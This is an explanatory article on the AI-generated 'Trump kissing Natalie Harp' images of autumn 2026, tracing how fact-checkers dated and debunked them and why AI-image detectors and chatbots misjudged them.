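# The viral photos of Trump kissing a woman: what they were and how they were checked

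## What the photos showed and what is known about them

In the autumn of 2026, two sets of AI-generated images that appeared to show US President Donald Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course spread on X, Threads and Instagram. Posts claimed the woman was Natalie Harp, a White House aide. The September images appeared on 14 September and barely show the woman's face. The December images, which were online by 26 November, clearly show a face that is not Harp's.

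Matt Novak, a reporter at the technology site Gizmodo, compared one of the December images with a press photograph of Harp at an Oval Office bill signing on 3 February 2026. In *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, Novak (2026) pointed out that the two faces plainly differ. The picture could still have been a real photograph of Trump with another woman, and Novak treated that as a separate question. Other evidence, including an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools in the picture itself, showed that the image was made with AI and did not record a real kiss.

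### Natalie Harp and the Ossoff remark

Harp, 35, is an executive assistant to Trump and a former host on the television channel One America News. The fact-checking site Snopes describes her as an aide who reportedly works closely with Trump on his online presence. She travels with him and is nicknamed the "human printer" because she prints out flattering news coverage for him.

Few people outside politics knew Natalie Harp's name until Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, drew attention to her during the 2026 midterm campaign. According to Snopes, Ossoff mentioned her in August while mocking Trump, and conservative figures criticised him for it. In Novak's (2026) account, published a few weeks later as *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Ossoff said in a speech that Trump loved to travel with her. Ossoff did not say the two were having an affair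 or mention sex, but some conservative commentators heard an accusation anyway and objected to it. Novak paraphrases the speech and openly scorns those commentators, so his account is better evidence of what Ossoff left out than of how pointed the remark sounded to the audience.

Online rumours went well beyond anything the senator had said. Snopes found that some news reports, and a book by the journalist Michael Wolff, had fed speculation about an affair without any proof of inappropriate behaviour. The first picture appeared amid this speculation. In *Trump in trouble as his obsession with lies and fakes*, Rozsa quotes Kaivan Shroff, an opinion writer for MS NOW, who thought that weeks of coverage of Harp's closeness to Trump were enough to fuel the fake. Nobody has measured this, but the timing is consistent with it, since the September images appeared within weeks of Ossoff's remark.

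### The September images

The first picture shows Trump kissing the woman on a golf course, with his hand on her lower back. Both a clear version and a blurry, low-resolution one circulated. The woman's hand has six fingers in the clear version, but such details are much harder to see in the blurry one.

Scott Nover and Miriam Waldvogel of *The Washington Post* looked for the oldest copies with reverse-image search, which finds web pages that carry a given picture. They report in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes* (2026) that both versions first surfaced on Monday 14 September. That evening an X user identified as Mykhailo Rohoza posted the clear version, in one of the first shares to go viral. He later told the *Post* that he had meant it as a joke and that the post had passed 10 million views. The same day Keith Edwards, a popular left-wing influencer,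 used the clear version as the thumbnail of a YouTube video that did not discuss the image.

The claim that the picture was taken in Ireland came from the posts, not from anything in the picture. In an X post dated 15 September, a user shared the blurry version and asked whether this was Trump "at his golf course in Ireland over the weekend". A day later, Ζώταλη (2026) reported in *Χαμός στις ΗΠΑ*, an article on the Greek edition of HuffPost, that several X users were linking the picture to Trump's recent visit to Ireland.

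Journalists grew more confident over the week that the photo was fake. On Tuesday 15 September Novak wrote only that it "probably isn't real", because a blurry version also existed and there was a small chance that somebody had sharpened a genuine photograph and spoiled the hand. The White House called the photo a fake on Wednesday, a date given in Raw Story's *Trump White House scrambles after ‘kissing’ photo with devoted aide goes viral* (2026). On Thursday Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC fact-checker, published a nine-part thread on X in which he examined both versions and judged them fake. On Friday the Italian outlet Open published a fact-check that described several versions, some sharper and some more blurred. Zazoom's *La foto di Trump che bacia Natalie Harp è generata con l’IA* (2026) reproduces that fact-check.

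The detailed *Post* report came out on Saturday 19 September, according to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site that summarized it the next day in *特朗普和美女助手“出轨照”疯传，美媒辟谣* (2026). That was five days after the first copies of the picture appeared, and outlets had already covered it in English, Greek and Italian. View counts from that week differ. In the conservative *Western Journal* on 20 September, Austin (2026) put the number of people who had seen the picture at 5.5 million in *Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax of Trump Kissing Young Woman Goes Viral*. That is about half of what Rohoza had claimed two days earlier for a single post, and neither figure measures how many people believed the picture was real.

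### The December images

The second set also shows Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course, but this time her face is visible. Novak, writing on 1 December, found a pixelated version and a sharper version of the pictures on Threads, X and Instagram, and could not tell which came first. The sharper version is in some ways worse, because the lettering on Trump's hat is jumbled. Novak thought the September picture was the more realistic fake, though he added that it had shown little of the woman's face.

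Novak gave no start date for this set, but he linked to posts that carried it, and an X post's ID number contains the time of posting. X builds that number from a count of milliseconds that began on 4 November 2010. Removing the last 22 binary digits leaves the count, and adding it to the starting moment gives the time of posting. By this method, the X post that Novak linked, which carries the sharper version, went up at 21:11 UTC on 26 November 2026, the afternoon of Thanksgiving Day in Washington. As a check, the same method dates Rohoza's September post to 22:54 UTC on 14 September, just before seven in the evening in Washington, which agrees with the "Monday evening" in the *Post*. A similar calculation dates the Threads post in Novak's article to 27 November.

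These dates set a latest possible start. The December images were online by 26 November, and an older copy may exist.

On the same Thanksgiving Day, a website called USAtoss published a story about Trump and Harp on an "intimate Thanksgiving getaway" at Trump International Golf Club in West Palm Beach, Florida. The text describes Trump standing close behind Harp to teach her a golf swing, and the three pictures show them embracing and seemingly about to kiss. The fact-checking organisation Lead Stories examined the pictures the next day. Its article *AI Watermarks In Pictures Of Trump, Natalie Harp On 'Intimate Thanksgiving Getaway'* (2026) reports that all three carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools and that the site's domain was registered anonymously on 3 November. The site listed no owner or publisher.

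It is unclear whether the USAtoss pictures are the source of the December images. The subject, day and watermark match, but Lead Stories describes a couple about to kiss while Novak describes a kiss, and neither article connects its pictures to the other's. The Florida location can therefore be tied only to the USAtoss story, and Novak's article does not link the pictures he checked to any golf course.

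More fakes followed on 7 December, when two other websites ran stories with pictures of a "furious" Trump leaving the White House with Harp while Melania Trump looked on. Lead Stories' *FAKE Pictures Show 'Furious' Trump Leaving White House With Natalie Harp* (2026) showed that these pictures also carried OpenAI's watermark. They contain no kiss and no golf course, so they are a separate case, though they also involved obscure websites, stories about Harp and OpenAI's tools.

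### How a generator makes such a picture

An image generator is a program that has learned from a huge number of captioned pictures which arrangements of pixels tend to go with which words. Many generators use a method called diffusion. During training, the developers add random speckle to a picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains. The program receives the speckled picture and its caption, then estimates the added speckle. The developers' software adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times.

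To make a new picture, the user types a description, called a prompt, and the program starts from pure speckle. It estimates which part of the speckle doesn't belong in a picture that fits the prompt, removes some of it, and estimates again. It often takes a few dozen rounds to turn the speckle into a picture of a man, a woman and a golf course.

Other generators work more like a chatbot, which writes one word after another. They represent a picture as a long string of codes, predict each code from the prompt and the codes before it, and convert the finished string into pixels. OpenAI described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in 2025 as this kind of model.

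With either method, the program produces something with the general look of a hand or of lettering on a hat. The result is usually right, but now and then a hand has an extra finger. The program doesn't look up a photograph and paste it in, and it has no separate step that counts fingers or checks spelling.

The same mechanism may explain why Harp's face was wrong. Trump is among the most photographed people alive, so generators have had many pictures from which to learn what goes with his name. Harp attracted little attention until a few months before the pictures appeared, and Novak suggests that the generators probably had too little data to render her accurately. This is a guess, though a sensible one. A user can get around the problem by uploading a reference photo. The program converts the photo into numbers and uses them alongside the prompt to reproduce a face, a pose or a background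 in the new picture. Whoever made the December images either did not do this for Harp or got a poor likeness from it.

Both AI generation and AI editing can begin with an uploaded photo. An AI-generated image shows a scene that never took place in front of a camera, even if one of the faces came from a real photograph. An AI-edited image is a real photograph that an AI tool has partly changed, or only brightened or sharpened. Some editing tools replace only the area the user marks and leave the rest unchanged. Others regenerate the whole picture, which can alter small details the user didn't ask to change.

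Harp also appears in a well-known altered photograph. In September Trump posted a picture of himself with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on his platform Truth Social. Analysts concluded that someone had replaced an official in the original photograph with Harp, according to gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026). That picture was made from a real photograph of a meeting, but nobody has produced a source photograph for the kiss.

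A picture can also be both generated and edited with AI. Rohoza told Nover and Waldvogel that he had found a blurry copy of the September picture and used ChatGPT to brighten and enhance it. If so, his version is an AI-edited copy of an AI-generated image. The results page that Lead Stories got for the USAtoss pictures uses the wording "made or edited with OpenAI", which doesn't distinguish between the two.

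Journalists and fact-checkers tested the kiss pictures in several ways. They looked closely for visible errors, such as an extra finger or a face that didn't match the person named. They ran the pictures through AI-image detectors, which guess from visual patterns whether a generator made an image. They also used software that searches the pixels for a hidden signal, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, that an AI tool adds when it makes or processes a picture.

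## Inspecting the images and tracing their copies

Most people who doubted the kiss pictures first looked at them closely, which requires no software. They could examine a face in the December images and a hand in the clear September image.

### Comparing the face

Novak printed one of the December images next to the press photograph of Harp, which Alex Wong took for Getty Images. An agency photograph is a good reference because it comes with the photographer's name and a caption giving the person, place and date. At least one doctored picture of Harp, the one with Xi Jinping, was already circulating, so a checker who took a reference picture from social media could end up comparing one fake with another.

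Strangers' faces are harder to compare than most people expect. In *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, Burton, White and McNeill (2010) showed people pairs of good-quality photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. On the short version, which uses the 40 hardest pairs, the average score was about 81%, even though the photographs were clearer than a pixelated picture on Threads. Forensic examiners reduce the error by comparing one feature at a time, such as the ears or the hairline, in photographs taken from similar angles. Novak doesn't list the features that differ, but he prints the two faces side by side so readers can check his judgement.

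A mismatch rules out a genuine photograph of Trump with Harp but not one of Trump with somebody else, so anyone who thinks the latter is possible will ask who the woman is. If a generator made the scene, that question has no answer, because no woman stood in front of a camera. The program produced pixels to fit a prompt, and the face may resemble nobody or, by accident, a woman who has never met Trump. Only the maker can say whom the image was meant to show. Somebody who searches for a generated face online and finds a lookalike has therefore identified no one, and may attach the rumour to a second real woman.

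Novak suggested that the likeness was poor because image generators had been trained on few pictures of Harp. That would explain why a fake had the wrong face, but it doesn't help show that the picture is fake, because a real photograph of another woman wouldn't look like Harp either.

The September images hardly allow a face comparison. Keith Edwards, the YouTuber who used the picture as a thumbnail, told Snopes that only the back of the woman's head is visible and that he did not think the image alone could confirm her identity. His statement appears in The Daily Beast's *White House Addresses Viral AI Image of Trump and Natalie Harp*. The posts accompanying the picture named the woman as Harp, and weeks of news about Harp presumably made that easy to believe.

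### Fingers and lettering

The extra finger in the clear September image is on the woman's right hand. According to Nover and Waldvogel, a commenter replied to a popular X post with "Her hand has six fingers" and a close-up of the hand. This is more useful than a reply that only says "this is AI", because readers can count the fingers themselves instead of trusting the commenter.

The jumbled lettering on Trump's hat in the sharper of the December versions may come from software used to enlarge the picture rather than from the generator. If a letter covers only three or four pixels, the enlarging software has almost no detail to work from and has to make up the strokes.

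The sixth finger and the jumbled hat are limited as evidence because they show up in the sharp copies, which may be the product of later processing. Either error could come from the generator that made the scene or from a tool someone used on the picture afterwards. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of which copy came first.

The lack of an error proves even less. In September, Novak wrote that generators still made basic mistakes that people could spot if they looked closely, but he expected the checks to get harder. His December article doesn't mention extra fingers. Someone can also generate a dozen pictures, discard those with bad hands and post the best, so the pictures the public sees contain fewer errors than the generator usually makes.

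### How well people spot AI-generated images

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well people can tell AI-generated images from photographs. More than 12,500 people worldwide took their online quiz, "Real or Not", which showed one picture at a time and asked whether it was a photograph or AI-generated. They got 62% of about 287,000 judgements right, doing best with portraits of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes.

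If a viewer is right 62% of the time about real and AI-generated pictures alike, their judgment that a picture is AI-generated is weak evidence. If one in ten shocking political pictures in the viewer's feed is AI-generated, then 1,000 such pictures include 100 AI-generated ones, and the viewer correctly calls 62 of them AI. The viewer also wrongly calls 342 of the 900 real pictures AI. A picture the viewer calls AI therefore has about a 15% chance of being AI-generated (62 out of 404), up from 10% before the judgment. A different starting share would change these percentages, but the judgment would be equally weak evidence.

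In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Negar Kamali and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some fakes easier to spot. They put 450 AI-generated images and 149 real photographs on a website, where 50,444 participants made 749,828 judgements. The researchers varied how long each picture stayed on the screen, and people did better when they had longer to look. How well they did also depended on the complexity of the scene and the kind of error in it. AI-generated images that the researchers had picked by hand as convincing were harder to recognise.

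The same team sorted the errors into five groups, two of which fit the kiss pictures. A sixth finger is an anatomical error, and unreadable lettering falls in the group for objects that couldn't work as they should. The other three are an artificial look, such as waxy skin; broken physics, such as impossible shadows; and scenes that make no social or historical sense.

Participants in both studies knew that some of the pictures were fake and were trying to find them, while most people scrolling through X are not. The studies also used image generators that are now more than a year old. Both results therefore probably overstate how well viewers in late 2026 can spot fakes, though neither study shows by how much.

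### How reverse image search works

Inspection covers only one copy of a picture. A reverse image search for other copies can turn up an original photograph, a sharper version or an earlier date.

The search engine can't compare the picture pixel by pixel with billions of others. It reduces each picture to a short fingerprint beforehand and compares the fingerprints. Google and TinEye, a Canadian search engine that specialises in finding copies, don't publish their exact methods, but a simple public method called difference hashing gives the idea:

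1. Shrink the picture to a grid 9 pixels wide and 8 pixels high, in shades of grey.
2. In each row, compare every pixel with its right-hand neighbour. Write 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't.
3. Each row gives 8 digits, so the 8 rows give a fingerprint of 64 digits.
4. To compare two pictures, count the positions at which their fingerprints differ.

The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 of their 64 positions. Those of two copies of one picture differ in only a few, even if somebody has resized one copy, blurred it or saved it at lower quality, because the first step removes all the fine detail. A search with a clear copy of the kiss can therefore find a blurry one, and vice versa, but their nearly identical fingerprints don't show which copy is older.

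This simple method works poorly on pictures that have been cropped, mirrored or covered with large letters, and commercial engines use sturdier ones. Google also uses neural networks that turn each picture into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content. This finds copies that a plain fingerprint would miss, but it also brings up lookalikes, such as photographs of Trump on other golf courses, so a person still has to go through the results.

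At best, a reverse image search leads to the real picture behind a fake, as in Lead Stories' *Photo Of Trump Kissing Elite Model Look Participant Is NOT Authentic* (2025). A Threads user had posted what appeared to be Trump kissing a young woman and written, "I strongly doubt this is an edit." The search led to a March 2020 *Guardian* article about a 1991 yacht party that Trump had attended with contestants from a modelling competition. The article included a larger, unedited version of another picture from the Threads post. The fact-checkers could then compare the kiss with authentic photographs from the event.

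A larger copy of an image can also show errors that were cropped out of a smaller one. In May 2026, a picture circulated of Trump holding up a frightened little girl. Lead Stories' *Image Of Trump Holding Up Frightened Little Girl Is Fake* (2026) reports that a larger version included people who were later cropped out, one of whom had eyebrows growing out of their glasses.

No comparable original has turned up for the kiss. The Daily Beast also searched news agency photographs for any of Trump and Harp both wearing white on a golf course, and found none. Agencies do photograph the two in that setting. On 28 June 2026 a Reuters photographer took a picture of Harp with Trump and the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, at a golf course in Washington. The empty result is therefore some evidence against a genuine original, but it can't exclude a snapshot by a passer-by, which is the sort of picture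 a blurry copy suggests.

### Tracing the September copies

Nover and Waldvogel traced the two versions to Monday 14 September using Google and TinEye. A search engine's date is usually the day its software first found the copy, which can be later than the day it was posted. Much of what people post on X, Threads and Instagram never enters a search index, and neither do messages in private groups. So "first surfaced on Monday" means that the searches found nothing older.

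Keith Edwards's video thumbnail was among the earliest copies. On Wednesday, the Daily Beast called it the first use of the picture, based on a reverse image search. A few days later, the *Post* called it only one of the earliest known uses. The *Post*'s wording is safer because search engines cover YouTube pages well but posts on X patchily, so a thumbnail can top the results without being the oldest copy. YouTube also lets creators replace a thumbnail after uploading a video, so the video's upload time doesn't show when the picture appeared there.

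Edwards told the *Post* that his "thumbnail team found the image online". He said the team hadn't created or altered the underlying image and hadn't checked where it came from or who the woman was. The thumbnail had the letters "WTF" over the picture and was still in place when the *Post* published its article. Nover and Waldvogel asked him where his team had found the image, but he did not answer, which leaves a gap because that information could have led to an older copy.

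Edwards had posted a fake picture of Trump before. On 11 December 2025, his X account shared an image of the president leaning on a walker, with a caption saying it had "leaked" moments after Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. Duke (2025), in *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real*, found that the image was made with Google's AI tools and thought it might be satire because it appeared so soon after the signing. The episode suggests that pictures on Edwards's channels need checking like any others. It is not evidence that he or his team made the kissing images, which he denies.

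Mykhailo Rohoza, whose post on X went viral, told the *Post* that he did not make the picture either. He said the "blurry, low-quality version" he brightened with ChatGPT came from X, but he couldn't remember who had posted it. He also insisted that he had not altered the fingers, writing that all six "were already present in the image I found".

Rohoza's post went up at 22:54 UTC on 14 September. The blurry copy that Novak linked, in the post that asked about Ireland, went up almost two hours later, at 00:45 UTC on 15 September, judging by the post's ID number. It was still Monday evening in Washington. So Rohoza can't have started from that post, and if his account is right, at least one older blurry copy was on X before 22:54. None of the published accounts identifies it.

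Rohoza says he could see six fingers in his blurry copy, which is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. The Daily Beast reports that Snopes found the blurry version too low in resolution to show the usual signs of AI. Both statements can be true if blurry copies of different quality were circulating, and the Italian fact-check from that week describes several versions with different degrees of blur. Rohoza may also be misremembering, or the sharp version may be influencing how he now sees the blurry hand. Nobody can check without the file he started from. His edit also affects the watermark evidence.

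### Tracing the December copies

Novak could not tell whether the sharper or the pixelated version of this image came first. Gizmodo's file name for its picture of the sharper version contains the word "upscaled", so somebody there apparently suspected that the pixelated one came first.

An X account with the same handle as the Threads account in Novak's article had spread another doctored picture in September, showing Melania Trump beside the television personality Caitlyn Jenner. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison* (2026), the photograph of Melania Trump was real, from 21 January 2025, while the image of Jenner carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. The two accounts may belong to different people, since anyone can register a matching name on another platform, and whoever posted the pictures didn't necessarily make them.

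Lead Stories kept a better record of the similar pictures on the USAtoss website. Its article links to a copy of the page that the Internet Archive saved at 08:22 UTC on 27 November, the morning after publication. The copy proves that the pictures were on the page by then, and it remains available if the owner changes the story or takes the site down. If someone had archived the first blurry copy of the September picture, much of the argument about its age would be unnecessary.

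### Which September version came first

Hany Farid, an expert on AI-generated images at Dartmouth College, told Nover and Waldvogel that the clear version most likely came first. He thought somebody might have made the blurry one to remove the AI watermark. Detectors from two companies had flagged the blurry picture, which suggested to him that someone had then tried to sharpen it.

Novak had concluded on Tuesday that the versions came in the same order, but he suggested a different motive, that people blurred the clear fake to hide its visible errors. He added that digital cameras have no need to produce blurry, pixelated pictures, but a phone picture taken from far away and then cropped can look just like that, and so can a screenshot of a screenshot. A faker can also ask the generator for a grainy, distant snapshot from the start, so the blurry version might come first and still be a fake.

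Rohoza's and Farid's accounts can both be right, although they appear to conflict because Rohoza says he made a clear copy from a blurry one. A generator may have produced a clear picture, somebody may have blurred it, and Rohoza may have found the blurry copy and sharpened it. In that case, there were two clear versions, the original and Rohoza's.

If Edwards's thumbnail was online before Rohoza's post, then a clear version existed independently of Rohoza's edit. The *Post* gives only the day for the thumbnail, so it's unclear which came first. Comparing the details of the two clear copies might also help. ChatGPT would have had to invent fine detail that the blurry copy lacked, such as single strands of hair or creases in a shirt. If the thumbnail and Rohoza's picture matched in these details, one would almost certainly derive from the other, or both from a shared clear source. Different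 details would suggest separate attempts at sharpening, or one original and one reconstruction. Neither the *Post* nor The Daily Beast reports such a comparison.

The order in which the clear and blurry versions were made matters because it affects what the sixth finger is evidence of. If a generator made the clear picture first, the finger is an error in the original image, the scene is fake, and the blurry version is a fake with the error hidden. If the blurry picture was a real photograph that somebody later upscaled, the upscaling software could have added the finger, leaving a classic sign of fakery in a picture of a real event. Novak was cautious on Tuesday because of this second possibility, though he considered it unlikely.

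A picture needs at least two pixels to show a finger and the gap next to it, so six fingers in a row need about twelve. If a hand is 60 pixels wide and somebody shrinks the picture to a tenth of its width, the hand is left with 6 pixels, too few to count the fingers. Blurring without shrinking has a similar effect, since it mixes each finger with the gaps on either side.

Upscaling can't recover the detail lost when a picture is shrunk. Software that makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high has to fill in 15 of every 16 pixels. Many different sharp pictures, some showing a hand with five fingers and others a hand with six, would shrink to the same blurry one. The software produces a plausible version, which may be wrong. In 2020, users of PULSE, a program from researchers at Duke University, gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a sharp face of a white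 man that matched the pixelated picture when shrunk again. A checker comparing faces should therefore use a less processed copy instead of an upscaled one if one exists.

This also explains why the two September files alone don't show which version was made from the other. A checker can shrink or blur the clear version and see whether it matches the blurry one. If it does, the blurry version may well come from the clear one. But a good upscaler is designed to produce the same match, so the test would give much the same result if the clear version came from the blurry one. The edges of the pictures are sometimes more informative. If one copy shows a strip of grass or a bystander that the other lacks, as in the case of the frightened girl, it can't be a simple crop of the other. But an AI tool can also add new surroundings to a picture.

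Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC examined the images in an X thread on Thursday 17 September, which Nover and Waldvogel call perhaps the most thorough dismantling of the hoax. According to their article, he checked the clear and blurry versions separately. A check for OpenAI's watermark quickly gave a result for the clear version. The first blurry copies he tried gave none, so he kept looking for other copies of the same picture until he found one that Google's check flagged.

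He could not establish who had posted the picture first, or whether the clear or the blurry version was older. Farid and Novak favored the clear version as the older one, but neither cites a dated copy that would confirm it, so his position is better supported. Farid's order is still more likely, because it explains the blur and there is a plausible motive for it. Settling the question would require a dated copy from before Monday evening, or the original file from its maker. Sardarizadeh's conclusion that both versions were fake did not depend on the order, because he had found separate evidence of AI for each.

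## Why AI-image detectors and chatbots called the images real

Few people trace the copies of a suspicious picture. Uploading it to a checking website or asking a chatbot is much quicker, but many of these tools gave the wrong answer about the kiss pictures.

### The verdicts

In December, Novak ran the second set of pictures through ZeroGPT, which rated the image "93% real", and imagedetector.com, which rated it real with "high" confidence. ZeroGPT is one of the top Google results for checking whether a picture is fake, so others who tried to check the image may well have got the same answer. Novak says people often cite such results as proof that a fake is real. He got the correct answer from SynthID.com, which checks for a hidden mark rather than estimating whether an image is real.

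In September, Novak had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether the first picture was real. The answer listed "signs that lean toward 'real photo'", including consistent light and shadows and the "natural depth of field falloff" (the way the background blurs with distance). It also called the hands and fingers "anatomically consistent", although the clear version shows six fingers on one hand. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT gave similar answers, but Google's Gemini answered that the picture might be AI-generated, even though it found no SynthID watermark. Novak got "a big shrug" from the detectors he tried, and some leaned towards calling the picture real, but he doesn't name them or give their scores.

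According to Hany Farid, two detectors flagged the blurry September picture. These may have been watermark checkers rather than tools that guess whether an image is AI-generated. Nover and Waldvogel don't name the companies that made them, and they also call Google's and OpenAI's watermark checkers "AI detectors."

Each of Novak's results comes from a single try. He doesn't say which version of each chatbot he used, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. But larger tests suggest that his results weren't just bad luck.

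### How a detector turns a picture into a score

Developers train a detector on a large collection of correctly labelled photographs and AI-generated images. Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) retrained several detectors this way in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. Their largest training set held 800,000 images of each kind.

The detector shrinks or crops each picture to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and a neural network converts it into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called features. Some features respond to fine texture and others to what the picture shows. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a single number, z, which is positive if the features point towards AI and negative if they point towards a photograph. A standard formula then squeezes z into the range between 0 and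 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 3 gives 0.95 and a z of −3 gives 0.05. As with a generator, training reduces the error through many small adjustments. The error here is the gap between the score and the correct answer (1 for AI, 0 for a photograph). The developers then freeze the weights and choose a threshold, usually 0.5. The website reports an uploaded picture as AI if it scores above the threshold.

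Some of the patterns that detectors pick up come from the way generators work. Many generators first produce a small internal version of the picture and then enlarge it, which leaves regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. One of the detectors that Konstantinidou and colleagues retrained, NPR, looks for exactly these. Most detectors have no such specific target, and nobody gives them a rule that hands have five fingers. Even the developers can't easily tell which patterns produced a particular score. Jon Gillham, who runs the detection company Originality.ai, calls such systems "a little bit of a black box" in Gizmodo's *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?*

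### What "93% real" means

If ZeroGPT's image tool works in the usual way, "93% real" means the picture got an AI score of 0.07, which corresponds to a z of about −2.6. Readers could easily mistake this for a 93% chance that the photo is real.

That is wrong because the percentage can change a great deal without the detector getting any better or worse. If the developers doubled every z, each picture would stay on the same side of the threshold, so the detector would make the same mistakes. But the kiss picture would come out as 99.4% real, or 78% if they halved every z instead.

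The percentage works as a probability only if about 93 of every 100 pictures rated "93% real" are real. Developers can check this and adjust the scale, a process called calibration, but the result only holds for pictures like those used in the check. A scale calibrated on holiday photographs and last year's AI art may be badly off for a blurry political picture from a new generator.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested Community Forensics, a detector trained on 2.7 million images. Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, collected 2,000 pictures from X that people had made with GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's image generator, in the week after its release in April 2026. He compared them with 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The detector flagged only 7.5% of the AI-generated pictures. Its scores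 partly separated the two groups, but at a threshold far below 0.5, because most of the AI-generated pictures scored low and the real photographs scored even lower. A website that converted those scores into percentages would have labelled most of the fakes as probably real.

The chance that a picture is real also depends on things the detector does not take into account. An agency photograph with a named photographer and an anonymous picture with a six-fingered hand could both get a score of 0.07, but the agency photograph deserves more trust.

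Gillham compares detecting AI-written text to forecasting the weather, which deals in probabilities and is sometimes wrong. The comparison is useful for pictures too, though it may make detectors sound a little more reliable than they are. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained and can correct their percentages, but the operator of a free image checker rarely learns whether a picture was real.

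### New generators, compression and screenshots

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training set, and a newer generator may leave different ones. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors on 10,866 AI-generated pictures from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real photographs shared with misleading captions. All the pictures came from X posts for which users had written a Community Note, a correction that X can show beneath a post. A detector called RINE flagged about 75% of the AI-generated pictures from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Another, BFree, fell from 71% to 42%. The share of real photographs that the detectors wrongly flagged stayed roughly the same.

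Companies can retrain their detectors on pictures from a new generator only after that generator exists. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, told Gizmodo that he doesn't expect detectors to ever reach 100% accuracy.

Sharing a picture can also remove the traces that detectors rely on, which are often in the finest detail. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less exactly, since people hardly notice the loss. Shrinking is just as destructive, since a 12-megapixel picture reduced to 224 by 224 pixels keeps about one pixel for every 240. A screenshot redraws the picture at its on-screen size, and the platform compresses it again when somebody posts it.

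*TextRich* (2026), which tested several kinds of damage on pictures from GPT-Image-2, reports that compression and lower resolution both reduced the detection rate of the detector NPR, and that JPEG compression did the most harm. *REALIS* (2026) gives figures for a wider range of detectors using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-generated picture higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ready-made detectors averaged 0.72 on clean pictures and 0.54 on distorted copies. Detectors trained on the researchers' own collection fell from 0.87 to 0.65.

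Compression can shift detectors' scores as well as make them noisier. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) found that saving pictures in WebP, a common web format, raised the scores of real photographs by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) but hardly changed those of generated images. An adjustment based on real photographs nearly restored their scores but lowered those of the generated images by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. A threshold that works for clean files can therefore be wrong for compressed ones, and shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't correct both groups.

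Some detectors also learn misleading cues in training. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) points to a compression bias in GenImage, a large collection that many researchers use for training. Its photographs are JPEGs, while its generated images are in a format that loses no detail, so a detector can do well on such data by treating signs of JPEG compression as signs of a photograph. If somebody posts a fake on a platform that compresses it, the fake acquires the marks that the detector associates with real pictures.

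Any of these causes could have affected how detectors and chatbots judged the December images, which came from recent OpenAI tools and circulated in copies of differing sharpness. A checker would have to run the maker's original file and the shared copies through the same detector to find out which mattered most. Nobody has published such a test, and the original file hasn't surfaced.

### Error rates on pictures from social media

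A detector's true positive rate is the share of AI-generated pictures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of real pictures it wrongly flags. A detector can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on one of these measures.

For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), the test closest to the case of the kiss pictures, Yu, Zhang and colleagues searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts for pictures that had circulated in connection with public events and claims. Human reviewers accepted a picture as AI-generated or AI-edited only if there was evidence about that picture, such as an admission by its maker or a published investigation. The collection contains 600 such pictures and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table compares the *WildAIGC-Bench* results with those of Chrysidis and colleagues and of Ali.

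| Test | Tools | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues, about 21,700 pictures from X | 3 detectors | 41–53% | 25–31% |
| Same pictures | 3 chatbot models | 52–70% | 15–31% |
| Yu and colleagues, 1,238 pictures from news sites and posts | 10 detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Same pictures | 8 chatbot models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Ali, 4,000 pictures from X and Flickr | 3 free detectors | 7.5–85% | 0.1–17% |
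| 400 of the same pictures | Hive, a commercial detector | 84% | 0% |

On average, the detectors in Yu and colleagues' test labeled 72% of fakes as real, along with 88% of real photographs, so a verdict of "real" is very weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is fake, that verdict lowers the chance only to 45%. If the viewer has already noticed six fingers on a hand and puts the chance at 90%, it drops only to 88%.

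The same detectors scored much higher in other tests. One averaged 95% on eight older collections but 61% on this one. Both figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes flagged and the share of photographs accepted as real, so guessing would score 50%. Many older collections consist of files straight from a generator or pictures from accounts that openly post AI art. Yu and colleagues gathered fakes that had circulated as evidence of something. These are presumably more convincing, and some are real photographs with only a small edit.

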